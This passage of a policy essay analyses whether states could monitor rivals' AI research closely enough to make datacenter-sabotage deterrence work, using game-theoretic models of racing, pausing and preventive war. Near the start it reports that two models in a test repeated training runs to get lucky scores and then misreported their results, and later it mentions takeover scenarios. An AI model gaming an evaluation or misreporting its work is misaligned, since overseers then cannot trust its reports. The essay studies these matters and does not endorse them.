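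*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test by Epoch AI, which asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new training method using 3,000 hours of GPU time each. Epoch AI compared the results with a method recently published by human researchers that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and it appeared to have copied earlier work. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Two newer models that probably knew the published method from their training data did better but did not match it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they call recent progress exceptionally fast.

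Both models in the test repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a good score by luck, and then wrote misleading accounts of what they had achieved. This should worry an intelligence agency, because a spy who stole one of these accounts and believed it would report that an AI had made a significant discovery by itself.

On this evidence, no company had begun an intelligence recursion by the strict definition. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that the company now has an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving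 inference (running trained models).

Yet AI was already speeding up research a great deal. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR interviewed staff and examined internal data that no outside body would normally see, including training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main finding was that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

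Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in the company's effective research labor. AI researchers speed up only the algorithms, so algorithmic progress must run perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If experiments matter as much as labor, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, so effective labor must grow by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Because good ideas also get harder to find, Cotra estimates that the increase must be about tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported an increase of about twelvefold.

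If Cotra is right, a rival that tracked only the improvement of Anthropic's models would see a twofold change even though the effective labor behind them had grown about tenfold. A rival without access to unreleased models might see no change because, as Mowshowitz notes, the public models alone do not clearly show an acceleration.

The episode also shows that careful people can disagree about whether a company has crossed even a numerical threshold. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company meets the threshold for dramatic acceleration when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic stated in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, reading METR's report, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*,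 places the world in the "early-to-middle stages" of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that "We are not there yet," but it uses the term more strictly, for what amounts to an intelligence recursion.

METR had the company's cooperation and still reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. A foreign agency would have less access, and MAIM sets no numerical threshold for its red line. In Hendrycks and Khoja's favor, these disputes concern a factor of about two. It would be harder to mistake research that ran many times faster with nobody directing it, at least for someone with sources inside the laboratory, but that certainty would probably come late.

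### False alarms and missed threats

In the AI Frontiers commentary, Arnold divides the possible mistakes into false positives and false negatives. In a false positive, a state sabotages a harmless project, which may bring retaliation. In a false negative, a state does nothing while its rival gains a decisive lead, for instance because its spies overlooked a powerful new model architecture. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to learn to tell destabilizing projects from acceptable ones, so that they don't attack datacenters that only serve consumers. Arnold doubts that either government could do this both accurately and quickly.

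In 2026, an agency that tested only Anthropic's public products would have missed the acceleration, while one that relied on benchmarks could have overestimated AI progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of task AI can complete with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

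How many false alarms a government should accept in order to miss fewer threats depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that a project is a decisive threat, C the cost of attacking it (including any retaliation), s the chance that an attack stops a real threat, and L the loss averted if it does. An attack is worth an expected psL and costs C, so the state should attack if

p > C / (sL).

Suppose, as an invented example, that C = 30, s = 0.6, and one project in ten is a decisive threat. A state with no monitoring knows only this 10% base rate. Monitor A detects 80% of real threats but raises a false alarm over 20% of harmless projects. Monitor B detects 95% of real threats and raises a false alarm over only 2% of harmless projects.

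Most projects are harmless, so an alarm from monitor A means less than it seems to. The probability that a project is a threat after such an alarm is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%.

For monitor B the same calculation gives 0.095 / 0.113, or about 84%. Without an alarm, the probability falls to 2.7% with monitor A and 0.6% with monitor B. Comparing these probabilities with the threshold shows how often the state attacks.

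| Loss averted (L) | Threshold for attack | Attacks with no monitor | Attacks with monitor A | Attacks with monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | Never | Never | 11.3% of the time |
| 300 | 16.7% | Never | 26% of the time | 11.3% of the time |
| 1,000 | 5% | Always | 26% of the time | 11.3% of the time |
| 3,000 | 1.7% | Always | Always | 11.3% of the time |

When the loss is 100, only monitor B can make the state confident enough to attack, so better visibility raises the risk of attack from zero to 11.3%. When the loss is 1,000, the state attacks even without evidence of a threat unless it receives reassuring evidence, so better visibility greatly reduces the risk. Monitor A does the most harm at losses between these two. At a loss of 300, its alarms are reliable enough to trigger an attack, and about 70% of the resulting attacks hit harmless projects.

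Visibility can therefore stabilize deterrence or encourage attack, depending on what governments believe is at stake. "Superintelligence Strategy" describes the stakes as survival, and on that view better monitoring should mostly prevent attacks. Governments that take superintelligence less seriously would be nearer the top of the table, where better monitoring gives them a new reason to attack. Abecassis asks why states have not gone beyond export controls and threatened sabotage over AI. They may still be below the threshold, because they consider the danger remote or an attack not worth the consequences.

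A better monitor benefits the watching state even when it leads the state to attack more often. If a threat that isn't stopped causes a loss of 100, the state's expected loss without a monitor is 10. With monitor B, the expected loss falls to 7.7: 3.4 from carrying out attacks, 3.8 from threats that the attacks fail to stop, and 0.5 from threats that the state misses. Governments will therefore want to see more of their rivals' projects whether or not this makes the world more peaceful.

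The example assumes that the rival's behavior is fixed, but a state that knows it is being observed may slow down, hide its work or speed up, and any of these would change the 10% that the calculation starts from. The example also uses exact figures for quantities the government could only guess at. Two agencies that see the same alarm could disagree about L by a factor of ten and make opposite recommendations.

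### How long a state can wait

A state with unclear evidence can look for more before deciding whether to attack. Arnold describes a fearful government that learns its rival may be close to a breakthrough. It can wait for better information and risk acting too late, or it can attack and accept retaliation as a lesser evil than permanent domination.

The warning time is the length of a recursion minus the detection lag and the time a government needs to decide and act. Suppose the lag is two months and the decision and attack take three more. A year-long recursion would leave a warning time of seven months, but a three-month recursion would end before the attack was complete.

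Waiting is risky when delay makes an attack less likely to succeed, for example because the project has spread to more sites or has already produced what it was meant to produce. In the case above where the loss is 1,000, attacking at once with no monitor has an expected loss of 70, made up of 30 for the attack and 40 for the chance that the project is a real threat and the attack fails. Waiting for monitor B lowers the expected loss to about 46 if an attack would still succeed 60% of the time. If the delay halves the chance of success to 30%, the expected loss from waiting is about 75, and attacking blindly is the better option. The two options are equal when the later attack has about a 35% chance of success. Accurate monitoring therefore gives a frightened government reason to wait only if the warning comes early enough for an attack to still have a good chance of success.

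Forecasts of the time available vary widely. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days, in which no monitoring arrangement could help. Progress so far looks slower, since the acceleration at Anthropic built up over many months. But the warning time under MAIM runs from the start of full automation, and research might speed up much more after that point. Cotra calculates that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

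Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes how soon AI research could be fully automated from how quickly superintelligence would follow, two questions that forecasts of AI progress tend to merge. METR's findings persuaded Davidson that full automation is closer than it had seemed. They are weaker evidence about the pace of progress afterward, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research once labor is abundant, and some algorithmic advances may only appear in larger training runs. Laboratories could therefore automate their research completely and still take years to reach superintelligence.

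The range that Hendrycks and Khoja rely on, "months to years", is thus still reasonable, but it is too wide to plan with. Three years would leave time to negotiate and to verify what each side was doing, but three months might not be enough to agree on what the evidence meant.

### Earlier lines

Abecassis would avoid these problems by drawing red lines much earlier, at the fabrication of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacenters. States would then aim to prevent advanced AI development altogether, rather than deter one another in the middle of it.

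These lines meet the conditions for red lines far better. Frontier AI currently needs large numbers of advanced chips, so a state could hardly reach superintelligence without crossing them. Governments could also express a limit as a number of chips and argue about it in advance, which they cannot easily do with a limit on research autonomy. Satellites can detect a large datacenter long before it is finished, so a state that discovered a violation would have time to protest before it considered force.

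Abecassis acknowledges that the world would have to wait for some other benefits of advanced AI. The same chips that could train a superintelligence also run commercial services and scientific research, so a limit low enough to prevent that training would restrict these uses too. A limit above the capacity of today's largest datacenters would constrain nobody at present, while a lower one would require companies to shut down equipment they already use. The limit would also have to fall over time, because better algorithms let a project do more with the same hardware.

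An attack to enforce such a limit would also be hard to justify by the calculation above. Most datacenters that exceeded the limit would pose no decisive threat, so a state that bombed one would be punishing a violation more than removing a danger. Other governments might support the bombing if they had agreed to the limit beforehand, but otherwise it would look like an attack on an ordinary business.

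Hendrycks and Khoja do not oppose earlier lines, but they disagree with Abecassis about what comes first. They expect the threat of sabotage to produce transparency, which would then make stricter limits enforceable. Abecassis would start with limits that states can already monitor from outside, and accepts that these are much blunter.

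## How visibility could deter a secret race

The formal argument that visibility could keep the peace comes from research on preventive war. Theorists had generally held that a large, rapid shift in power is enough to cause such a war. They usually had in mind shifts caused by economic growth, which a rival's threats don't stop. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large shifts instead come from a government's decision to invest in its military, which a threat can deter.

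In one model of preventive war, a state chooses whether to arm, and a rival that sees it arming can attack before the balance of power changes. If the rival is certain to see the investment, the state does not arm, because it knows that doing so would bring a preventive war, and peace holds. If the investment might go unseen, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal its new strength once the rival can no longer prevent it. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

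Applied to MAIM, the model suggests that a state will not begin a bid for superintelligence if it expects a rival to notice in time to stop it, and that a state that trusts its own monitoring has no need to attack on suspicion. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the hoped-for result, in which both sides slow down together. Barnett and Scher think the threat of attack alone might lead countries to police themselves and avoid provocative projects, though they are unsure how stable this would be.

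The theory fits some AI projects better than others. A government that orders a secret intelligence recursion makes the kind of decision that Debs and Monteiro describe. When a company automates its research a little at a time because each step saves money, the process looks more like economic growth, and there may be no single decision for a threat to deter.

Uncertainty can make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states can foresee shifts in power, and has them estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than in standard models. The two findings are compatible because a government has less reason to attack now if it is unsure how much AI will matter in ten years, but more reason if it is unsure whether its rival has already started.

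### When a threat is enough

A small calculation shows how good the monitoring must be. Suppose a state that races for superintelligence gains G if nobody stops it and loses K if somebody does. Its rival detects the race in time with probability q, and an attack then stops the race with probability s. The race fails with probability qs, so its expected value is (1 − qs)G − qsK. If holding back is worth zero, the threat deters the state when

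qs > G / (G + K).

With invented values of G = 100 and K = 50, a race must have more than a two-thirds chance of failing to be deterred. If attacks work 90% of the time, the rival has to detect more than 74% of races. If attacks work only 60% of the time, even perfect detection fails to deter, because 60% is less than two thirds. Better monitoring would then deter a race only if attacks also worked more often.

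The watched state will also consider whether its rival would dare to attack. That adds a third probability to the product, and if all three are equal, each must be above 87%. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis notes that the attacking state may itself be unsure whether the milder steps on the escalation ladder work, and may have to try them to find out. *Against racing to AGI* raises the possibility that AI-assisted surveillance will help defenders too and make covert sabotage much harder. If cyberattacks also stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a threat to fire missiles at a nuclear power's datacenters is much less credible.

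The RAND critics object that a state loses as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. In the same formula, this in effect sets K at zero. Deterrence then requires a 100% chance of failure, so any chance of success makes racing worthwhile.

A racer's ability to try again does not by itself weaken deterrence, which partly answers the related objection that sabotage only delays a project. If every new attempt takes as many resources as the last and faces the same odds, a gamble that is not worth taking once is not worth repeating. Delay does weaken deterrence when the racer keeps its staff, its research and copies of its models, because it then loses little by being stopped and starts the next attempt from further ahead.

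Both objections also assume that a state that holds back gets nothing. But MAIM is aimed at bids for dominance, and Hendrycks and Khoja want states to attach their threats to especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, so that rivals choose safer ones. A state that holds back could then still develop and sell a great deal of AI. If this is worth H, the condition becomes

qs > (G − H) / (G + K).

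The table keeps G at 100 and shows how much difference this makes.

| Value of holding back (H) | Loss if stopped (K) | Chance of failure needed to deter | Detection needed if attacks work 90% of the time | Detection needed if attacks work 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0 | 50 | 67% | 74% | Impossible |
| 50 | 0 | 50% | 56% | 83% |
| 50 | 50 | 33% | 37% | 56% |

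A worthwhile alternative to racing can therefore deter a state more than a harsher penalty can. In this example, raising H from 0 to 50 deters a state that would lose nothing by being stopped, if its rival's monitoring is reasonably good. Restrictions on ordinary AI, such as export controls, would weaken this deterrence if they left the restrained state with less to lose.

Hendrycks and Khoja count the cost of protecting a project as a further deterrent, but protection also makes attacks less likely to work. In the second row of the table, with 80% detection, an unprotected race has an expected value of −8, so the state holds back. If it could spend 25 on protection that lowers the success rate of attacks from 90% to 60%, the expected value would rise to 3 and the state would race. Hendrycks and Khoja would be right if protection were less effective or more expensive.

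### Why restraint has to be safe

A state has little reason to hold back if its rival might attack it anyway. In the example with 80% detection and no protection, racing has an expected value of −8 and holding back is worth zero. Suppose the rival also attacks half the time when it has detected nothing, and a state whose harmless project is disabled also loses 50. The expected value then falls to −21.5 for racing and −22.5 for holding back, so the state does slightly better by racing. If the rival attacked every time, the state would lose an average of 35 by racing and 45 by holding back.

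Debs and Monteiro's argument is worrying here because poor monitoring tempts a state to race in secret and its rival to attack on suspicion, and the prospect of such attacks can make racing even more attractive. Good monitoring helps partly by letting a rival tell which states are racing, so a state that holds back is somewhat safer from attack.

Successful deterrence makes alarms less reliable. In the earlier attack-threshold example, where one project in ten was a decisive threat, an alarm from the better monitor was correct about 84% of the time. If deterrence reduces the threats to one project in a hundred, an alarm from the same monitor is correct only about 32% of the time. A government that understands this might hesitate to attack, and a rival that expects it to hesitate might decide to race. An imperfect monitor is therefore unlikely to eliminate secret races. It would help if the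 government could check an alarm before acting on it, for instance by asking for an inspection.

### Detection in time

Detection can deter a secret race only if it comes early enough for a rival to respond. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by critics of MAIM, raises the possibility that a state could reach superintelligence before its rival strikes and then use it to prevent the attack. If so, a rival that learns of the race when it is nearly over has no effective threat, however good its intelligence is.

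Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds this time limit into a model of two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. Either can secretly resume. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Monitoring produces evidence of cheating at a steady rate of m findings per month, so the chance of detection within a window of w months is

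1 − e^(−mw).

In Gan's model, a country that catches its rival cheating resumes development rather than sabotaging the rival. In the main example, a country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out successfully and 1.0 if its rival catches it and the race resumes. With these values, the deterrence formula above gives (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), so a chance of about 32% of being caught within the year is enough to deter cheating. The threshold is this low because compliance is almost as good as a successful breakout and a renewed race is much worse. Monitoring that takes 31 months on average to detect cheating would meet it.

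This is encouraging for deterrence, but it might not reassure a government that takes superintelligence seriously. If the other side did cheat, perhaps because it misjudged the odds, it would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would be willing to pay for in the example. A government that fears for its survival may want to be nearly certain of catching a cheater, even when much less monitoring would make cheating unprofitable.

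The window also shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding computing power and a follower that cheats can catch up faster. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. The monitoring needed to deter it becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up at the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

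These dates depend on assumed payoffs and on the assumption that even a temporary lead is decisive. In the same simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader resumes after three years and still reaches the most advanced level first. More generally, a detection lag that is tolerable when a regime begins may be far too long a few years later, even if nobody's monitoring gets worse.

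### How slow news keeps a race going

Deterrence may also have to work on states that are already racing, each of which would stop if it were sure the other would too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyze this problem for two firms. They suggest the model may also apply to states, such as the United States and China, but it does not include sabotage. A firm can only continue or stop, and once it stops, it cannot start again.

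Each firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's improves. While either firm keeps developing its technology, the leading firm's technology creates a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Once both stop, the risk disappears, and they keep earning money from what they have already built.

Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. They define τᴿ as the point at which a firm would prefer to stop if its rival's technology stayed where it was. Past this point, the risk of disaster exceeds the proportional gain in profits from further progress. They prove that neither firm ever goes past τᴿ. If one firm stops there, the other sees that its rival is no longer advancing and stops too. Each firm knows that stopping will end the race, so neither has a reason to continue.

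Perfect visibility thus limits the race but does not prevent it. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that the technology advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it. In one of their examples, a monopolist would stop after about 1.9 units of time, while competitors could continue for up to 3.5.

They then assume that news of a stop arrives at rate ω, after a random delay that averages 1/ω. Stopping first is now risky, because the rival keeps advancing until it finds out, and the danger of disaster continues. If news is slow enough, stopping first is worse than racing forever, so there is an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its behavior alone) in which both race until disaster strikes. Other equilibria, in which both stop, still exist, so slow news makes an endless race possible but not inevitable.

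In their simplest example, news is too slow when its rate is below

ω* = rα / (λ − α + β),

where r is the rate at which firms discount the future, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them, and λ is the risk of disaster per unit of time. A more dangerous technology reduces the speed of news required. With r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1, ω* is 1/15, so endless racing is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 units of time on average. A race in this example leads to disaster after one unit on average. The monitoring can be poor because the firms are so afraid of the technology.

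When news is fast, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would prefer the other to stop first. The firm that stops second gains only the progress it makes before it learns of the other's decision, which is proportional to 1/ω. Because this gain is small and both firms lose more the longer they both continue, neither will hold out for long. Fudenberg and Koh show that the expected overshoot beyond τᴿ is at most proportional to 1/ω. Once monitoring is very fast, doubling its speed roughly halves this limit.

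### When faster detection makes matters worse

So far each firm has known that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that either firm might be a type that never stops, whatever happens. They measure trust by the odds that a rival is rational, so odds of 0.09 mean a probability of about 8%.

The firms can end the race by both stopping at an agreed moment, or by one stopping first and waiting for the other to follow. Faster detection makes it easier to stop first, since a rational rival will learn of it and respond sooner. But it makes stopping together harder, because each firm is tempted to continue briefly to check that the other has really stopped. A firm that will find out soon loses little by checking, and if both firms reason this way, neither stops.

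The outcome therefore depends on the level of trust. If trust is too low, both firms race forever in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels, they may stop together at once or race forever. At high levels, a firm does better to stop first whenever its rival is too likely to hold out, which limits the probability of an endless race between two rational firms. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the example above, with trust fixed at odds of 0.09.

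| Average detection lag | Odds needed to stop together | Odds needed to stop first | What can happen at odds of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0.08 | 0.35 | Both stop at once, or neither ever stops |
| 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.12 | Neither ever stops |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.09 | One can stop first; up to a 90% chance that neither ever does |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.06 | One can stop first; up to a 39% chance that neither ever does |

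The firms can no longer stop together once the rate of news rises above about 0.43, an average lag of 2.3. Early stopping becomes possible again at a rate of about 1.79, a lag of 0.56, but one firm then has to stop first. Between these two rates, better monitoring has removed the only way to end the race.

In the example, faster detection ends early stopping only when each firm thinks its rival has roughly a 7% to 12% chance of being rational. Above that range, stopping first becomes worthwhile before stopping together fails, and below it, the firms could not have stopped together anyway. Other values would shift the range. The example is better evidence that modest improvements in monitoring can backfire than that they usually will.

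Even instant detection does not make up for a lack of trust. At odds of 0.09, the chance that two rational firms never stop could still be as high as 30%, and below odds of about 0.05 they always race. Hendrycks and Khoja think states would be unlikely to accept voluntary halts without a reliable way to both detect violations and prevent them from succeeding.

### Hidden capabilities

The limit in *Racing to Ruin* depends on stops being permanent, but a state can usually restart an AI project. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down, pause and resume at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' maximum speed of 1. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, so the firms can avoid all risk by "pacing", or advancing only as fast as safety research does.

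Whether they do so depends on how dangerous racing is. If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), where α and β again measure how progress affects profits, the firms cannot sustain pacing. If the risk is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and a permanent race regardless of circumstances is not. Between these limits, both are possible. (For a risk that changes as technology advances, Fudenberg and Koh use an equivalent constant risk.)

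Fudenberg and Koh then add an assumption relevant to MAIM, that firms develop models internally and reveal them only when they deploy them, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly abandons pacing can race for the whole lag before its rival notices. By then it has gained a lead equal to the lag multiplied by (1 − g), which lasts even if the rival races in response, because the rival cannot exceed the maximum speed. Fudenberg and Koh show that in the intermediate range of risk, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is below a certain threshold.

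The longest lag the firms can tolerate rises steeply with the danger, so rivals who are more afraid can cooperate with much poorer information about each other. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk whenever technology is ahead of safety, the intermediate range of risk runs from 0.5 to 1. At a risk of 0.6, the firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is below about 0.09 units of time. At a risk of 0.9, they can tolerate a lag of about 0.61, nearly seven times as long.

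The lag affects whether pacing is possible only when the risk is in the intermediate range. Below that range, even complete openness would not sustain pacing, and above it, pacing is an equilibrium however long the firms keep their models hidden. Racing together is also an equilibrium in this version of the model, for every lag and every level of risk, so transparency can make pacing possible but does not ensure that firms choose it.

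Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting outside evaluators such as METR work inside the company. Observers who judge a company by its public products learn of its progress late, by at least two months in Anthropic's case, and an embedded evaluator could remove most of that delay. A similar arrangement between states would require access that no government has yet agreed to give.

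### What carries over to sabotage

Fudenberg and Koh do not test MAIM in either of their papers. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* cites the proposal to sustain cooperation by threatening a rival's datacenters, but the firms in its model can respond to cheating only by changing their own speed. The result about hidden capabilities probably carries over best, since it depends on little more than a project advancing until somebody notices. Sabotage might even allow longer detection lags, but only while the project is still vulnerable, because an attack can take away part of a secret lead and resuming the race cannot.

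Sabotage could also reduce the trust that states need to stop together. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm hesitates to stop because its rival might not, and both odds in the table above rise with the cost of stopping alone. That cost would be smaller for a state that could disable a rival that kept going. If sabotage halved the cost and changed nothing else, the odds needed to stop together at a lag of 1.0 would fall from 0.14 to 0.07, and states with trust of 0.09 could stop together again.

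The assumption that a disaster would hurt everyone equally carries over worst, because MAIM has to deter a state that expects to control superintelligence and use it to dominate its rivals. Such a state sees little danger in racing, and Fudenberg and Koh find that no amount of transparency sustains pacing when the perceived danger is that low. The threat of sabotage would have to supply the missing danger, and visibility would matter only because it makes that threat effective.

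*Racing to Ruin* also describes a different kind of monitoring, in which a firm eventually receives conclusive proof that its rival has stopped. Under MAIM, a state looks for signs that a rival is racing, which is much easier than proving that no secret project exists anywhere. A government might therefore detect a large race fairly quickly but still be unable to confirm that its rival had given up.

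*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, reaches a less hopeful result with a model that does include sabotage. It treats the competition between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated encounters and preemptive strikes to the model makes the competition worse, although shared risks such as loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. In the basic game, a state is sabotaged even if it holds back, so the threat of sabotage cannot deter racing in the way that MAIM requires. For deterrence to work, a state must prefer to leave a restrained rival alone and have enough monitoring to tell when its rival is restrained.

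## How a visible lead could provoke an attack

A government with good monitoring may learn that its rival is holding back, but it may equally learn that the rival is pulling ahead. It could then lose its main reason for delaying an attack, which was uncertainty about the rival's progress.

### A promise the leader cannot make

In a 1995 article, "Rationalist Explanations for War", the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. He gave two main reasons. The first, as *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* summarizes it, is that states have private information about their own strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Better observability should help with this problem. The second is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when both sides have complete information.

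A simple model shows how. Suppose two rivals divide whatever they dispute each year. The lagging state now gets a share a, which will fall to b once the leader's AI project succeeds. All later years together are worth F times as much as this one. An attack on the project costs C and preserves the present balance. The leader can offer concessions to prevent the attack, but even if it gives up everything this year, the lagging state gains only an extra 1 − a. The lagging state therefore attacks if

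(a − b)F > (1 − a) + C.

With invented values of a = 0.5, b = 0.1, F = 10 and C = 2, the lagging state loses 4 by waiting and at most 2.5 by attacking, including the concessions it gives up. It therefore attacks, even though neither side is mistaken about anything. A guaranteed quarter share in future would be enough to prevent the attack, and the leader would gladly promise one, but nobody could enforce the promise once the project had succeeded.

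*Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States might make such a promise believable and describes two obstacles. Penalties that would hold a government to its promise today may look trivial once AI has multiplied its wealth and power. The government's aims may also change, because new people take office or because dominance becomes more tempting as it gets closer.

Most ways of proving good intentions run into these obstacles. Making a large sacrifice proves little, because an aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding an attack and would make the same sacrifice. A public pledge puts the government's reputation at stake, but voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy, and foreign governments would have little leverage over a state that dominated them. *Demonstrating Restraint* finds escrow more promising. The United States would hand over assets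 and get them back only if it kept its word, but the assets would have to be worth more to it than dominance.

An attack is less likely if the rival doubts that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that Washington would use it to destroy other countries' independence. In the example above, attacking is worthwhile only if the rival thinks it more than 62.5% likely that all three are true. If it considers each 80% likely, independently of the others, the combined probability is about 51% and it does not attack. If it then gets conclusive evidence that the United States is on course, the combined probability rises to 64% and it attacks.

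I chose these figures to lie close to the threshold, and a rival far from it would not change its mind so easily.

The example does show how uncertainty can prevent an attack. It also shows how Washington might offset the evidence of its lead by lowering the rival's estimate of Washington's hostility only slightly, from 80% to 78%.

The main objection to this step is that fear of retaliation would deter an attack. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI will not end the vulnerability of nuclear powers to one another. A state planning to disarm its rival could never rehearse the attack under real conditions, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. If Fearon is right, the lagging state's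 nuclear weapons still protect it from invasion, so it has less to lose by waiting. It also risks more by attacking, because its rival could retaliate. In the example, raising the cost of an attack from 2 to 3.5 is enough to prevent it.

Leaders might not share Fearon's confidence. In the same volume, Karl Mueller points out that a government may attack out of fear that a disarming strike is possible, even if such a strike is technically infeasible.

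### A window with a closing date

A state that expects to fall behind has a limited period in which an attack would still work. If it can watch its rival build datacenters, it can estimate when that period will end. German generals were in a similar position before 1914. They expected Russia to complete a major expansion of its army by about 1917, and some argued for war before then.

A government that knows it has a year before the window for an attack closes can spend most of that year negotiating, whereas one that thinks the window might close at any time has reason to act at once. But the danger then grows toward the end of the year, when the government must either attack or give up the option for good.

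Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, examine when such pressure might lead to war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter, quotes the four variables that they consider most important:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in power
- how effective the available preventive strategies are
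- how much those strategies cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including demands it might make once it is stronger

They think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first state. It is less likely if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a lagging state has time to catch up. Leaders must also believe they can use force without starting a general war that would be just as disastrous for them.

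Evidence of a rival's progress can make an expected shift in power look larger or closer, and knowledge of its facilities can make an attack more effective. Whether leaders think the rival is bound to turn on them depends more on its politics than on its computers, so visibility has less influence on that belief.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This fits poorly with MAIM's main focus, which is attacks by states that are behind. One possible reason follows from the model above. A state that expects its share of the benefits to fall from 90% to 50% loses as much as one that falls from 50% to 10%. But the leader's rival has only the remaining 10% to offer as compensation, so the leader is harder to buy off. The leader may also be able to attack with smaller losses, using capabilities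 gained from its AI. If this explanation is right, the most dangerous information to reveal might be that a follower is about to catch up.

Small leads weaken the argument for attacking. Wildeford and Delaney observe that the United States and China are probably only months apart. In the example, the lagging state loses 0.4 for each year that its rival stays ahead and 2.5 if it attacks, so it is better off attacking only if the lead would last more than six years. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. That is possible, but a lagging state would need evidence that the gap was about to widen, and it can infer little about that from the gap's present size.

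Mazarr replies differently in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, where he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries and factories would still have to make things, so some advantages would take years to appear. There would then be no single moment when a state could gain lasting dominance, or when its rival had a last chance to prevent it. Mazarr adds that, according to most reports, Chinese officials see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

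The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic partly fits this account because it built up over many months, but it fits less well with the expectation of a long transition. Mazarr also accepts that perceptions could change if one side came to fear a sudden strategic defeat.

### Reassurance that doubles as targeting

To show that it is not racing, a state might disclose where its computing power is and what it is being used for. A rival could use the same information to plan an attack.

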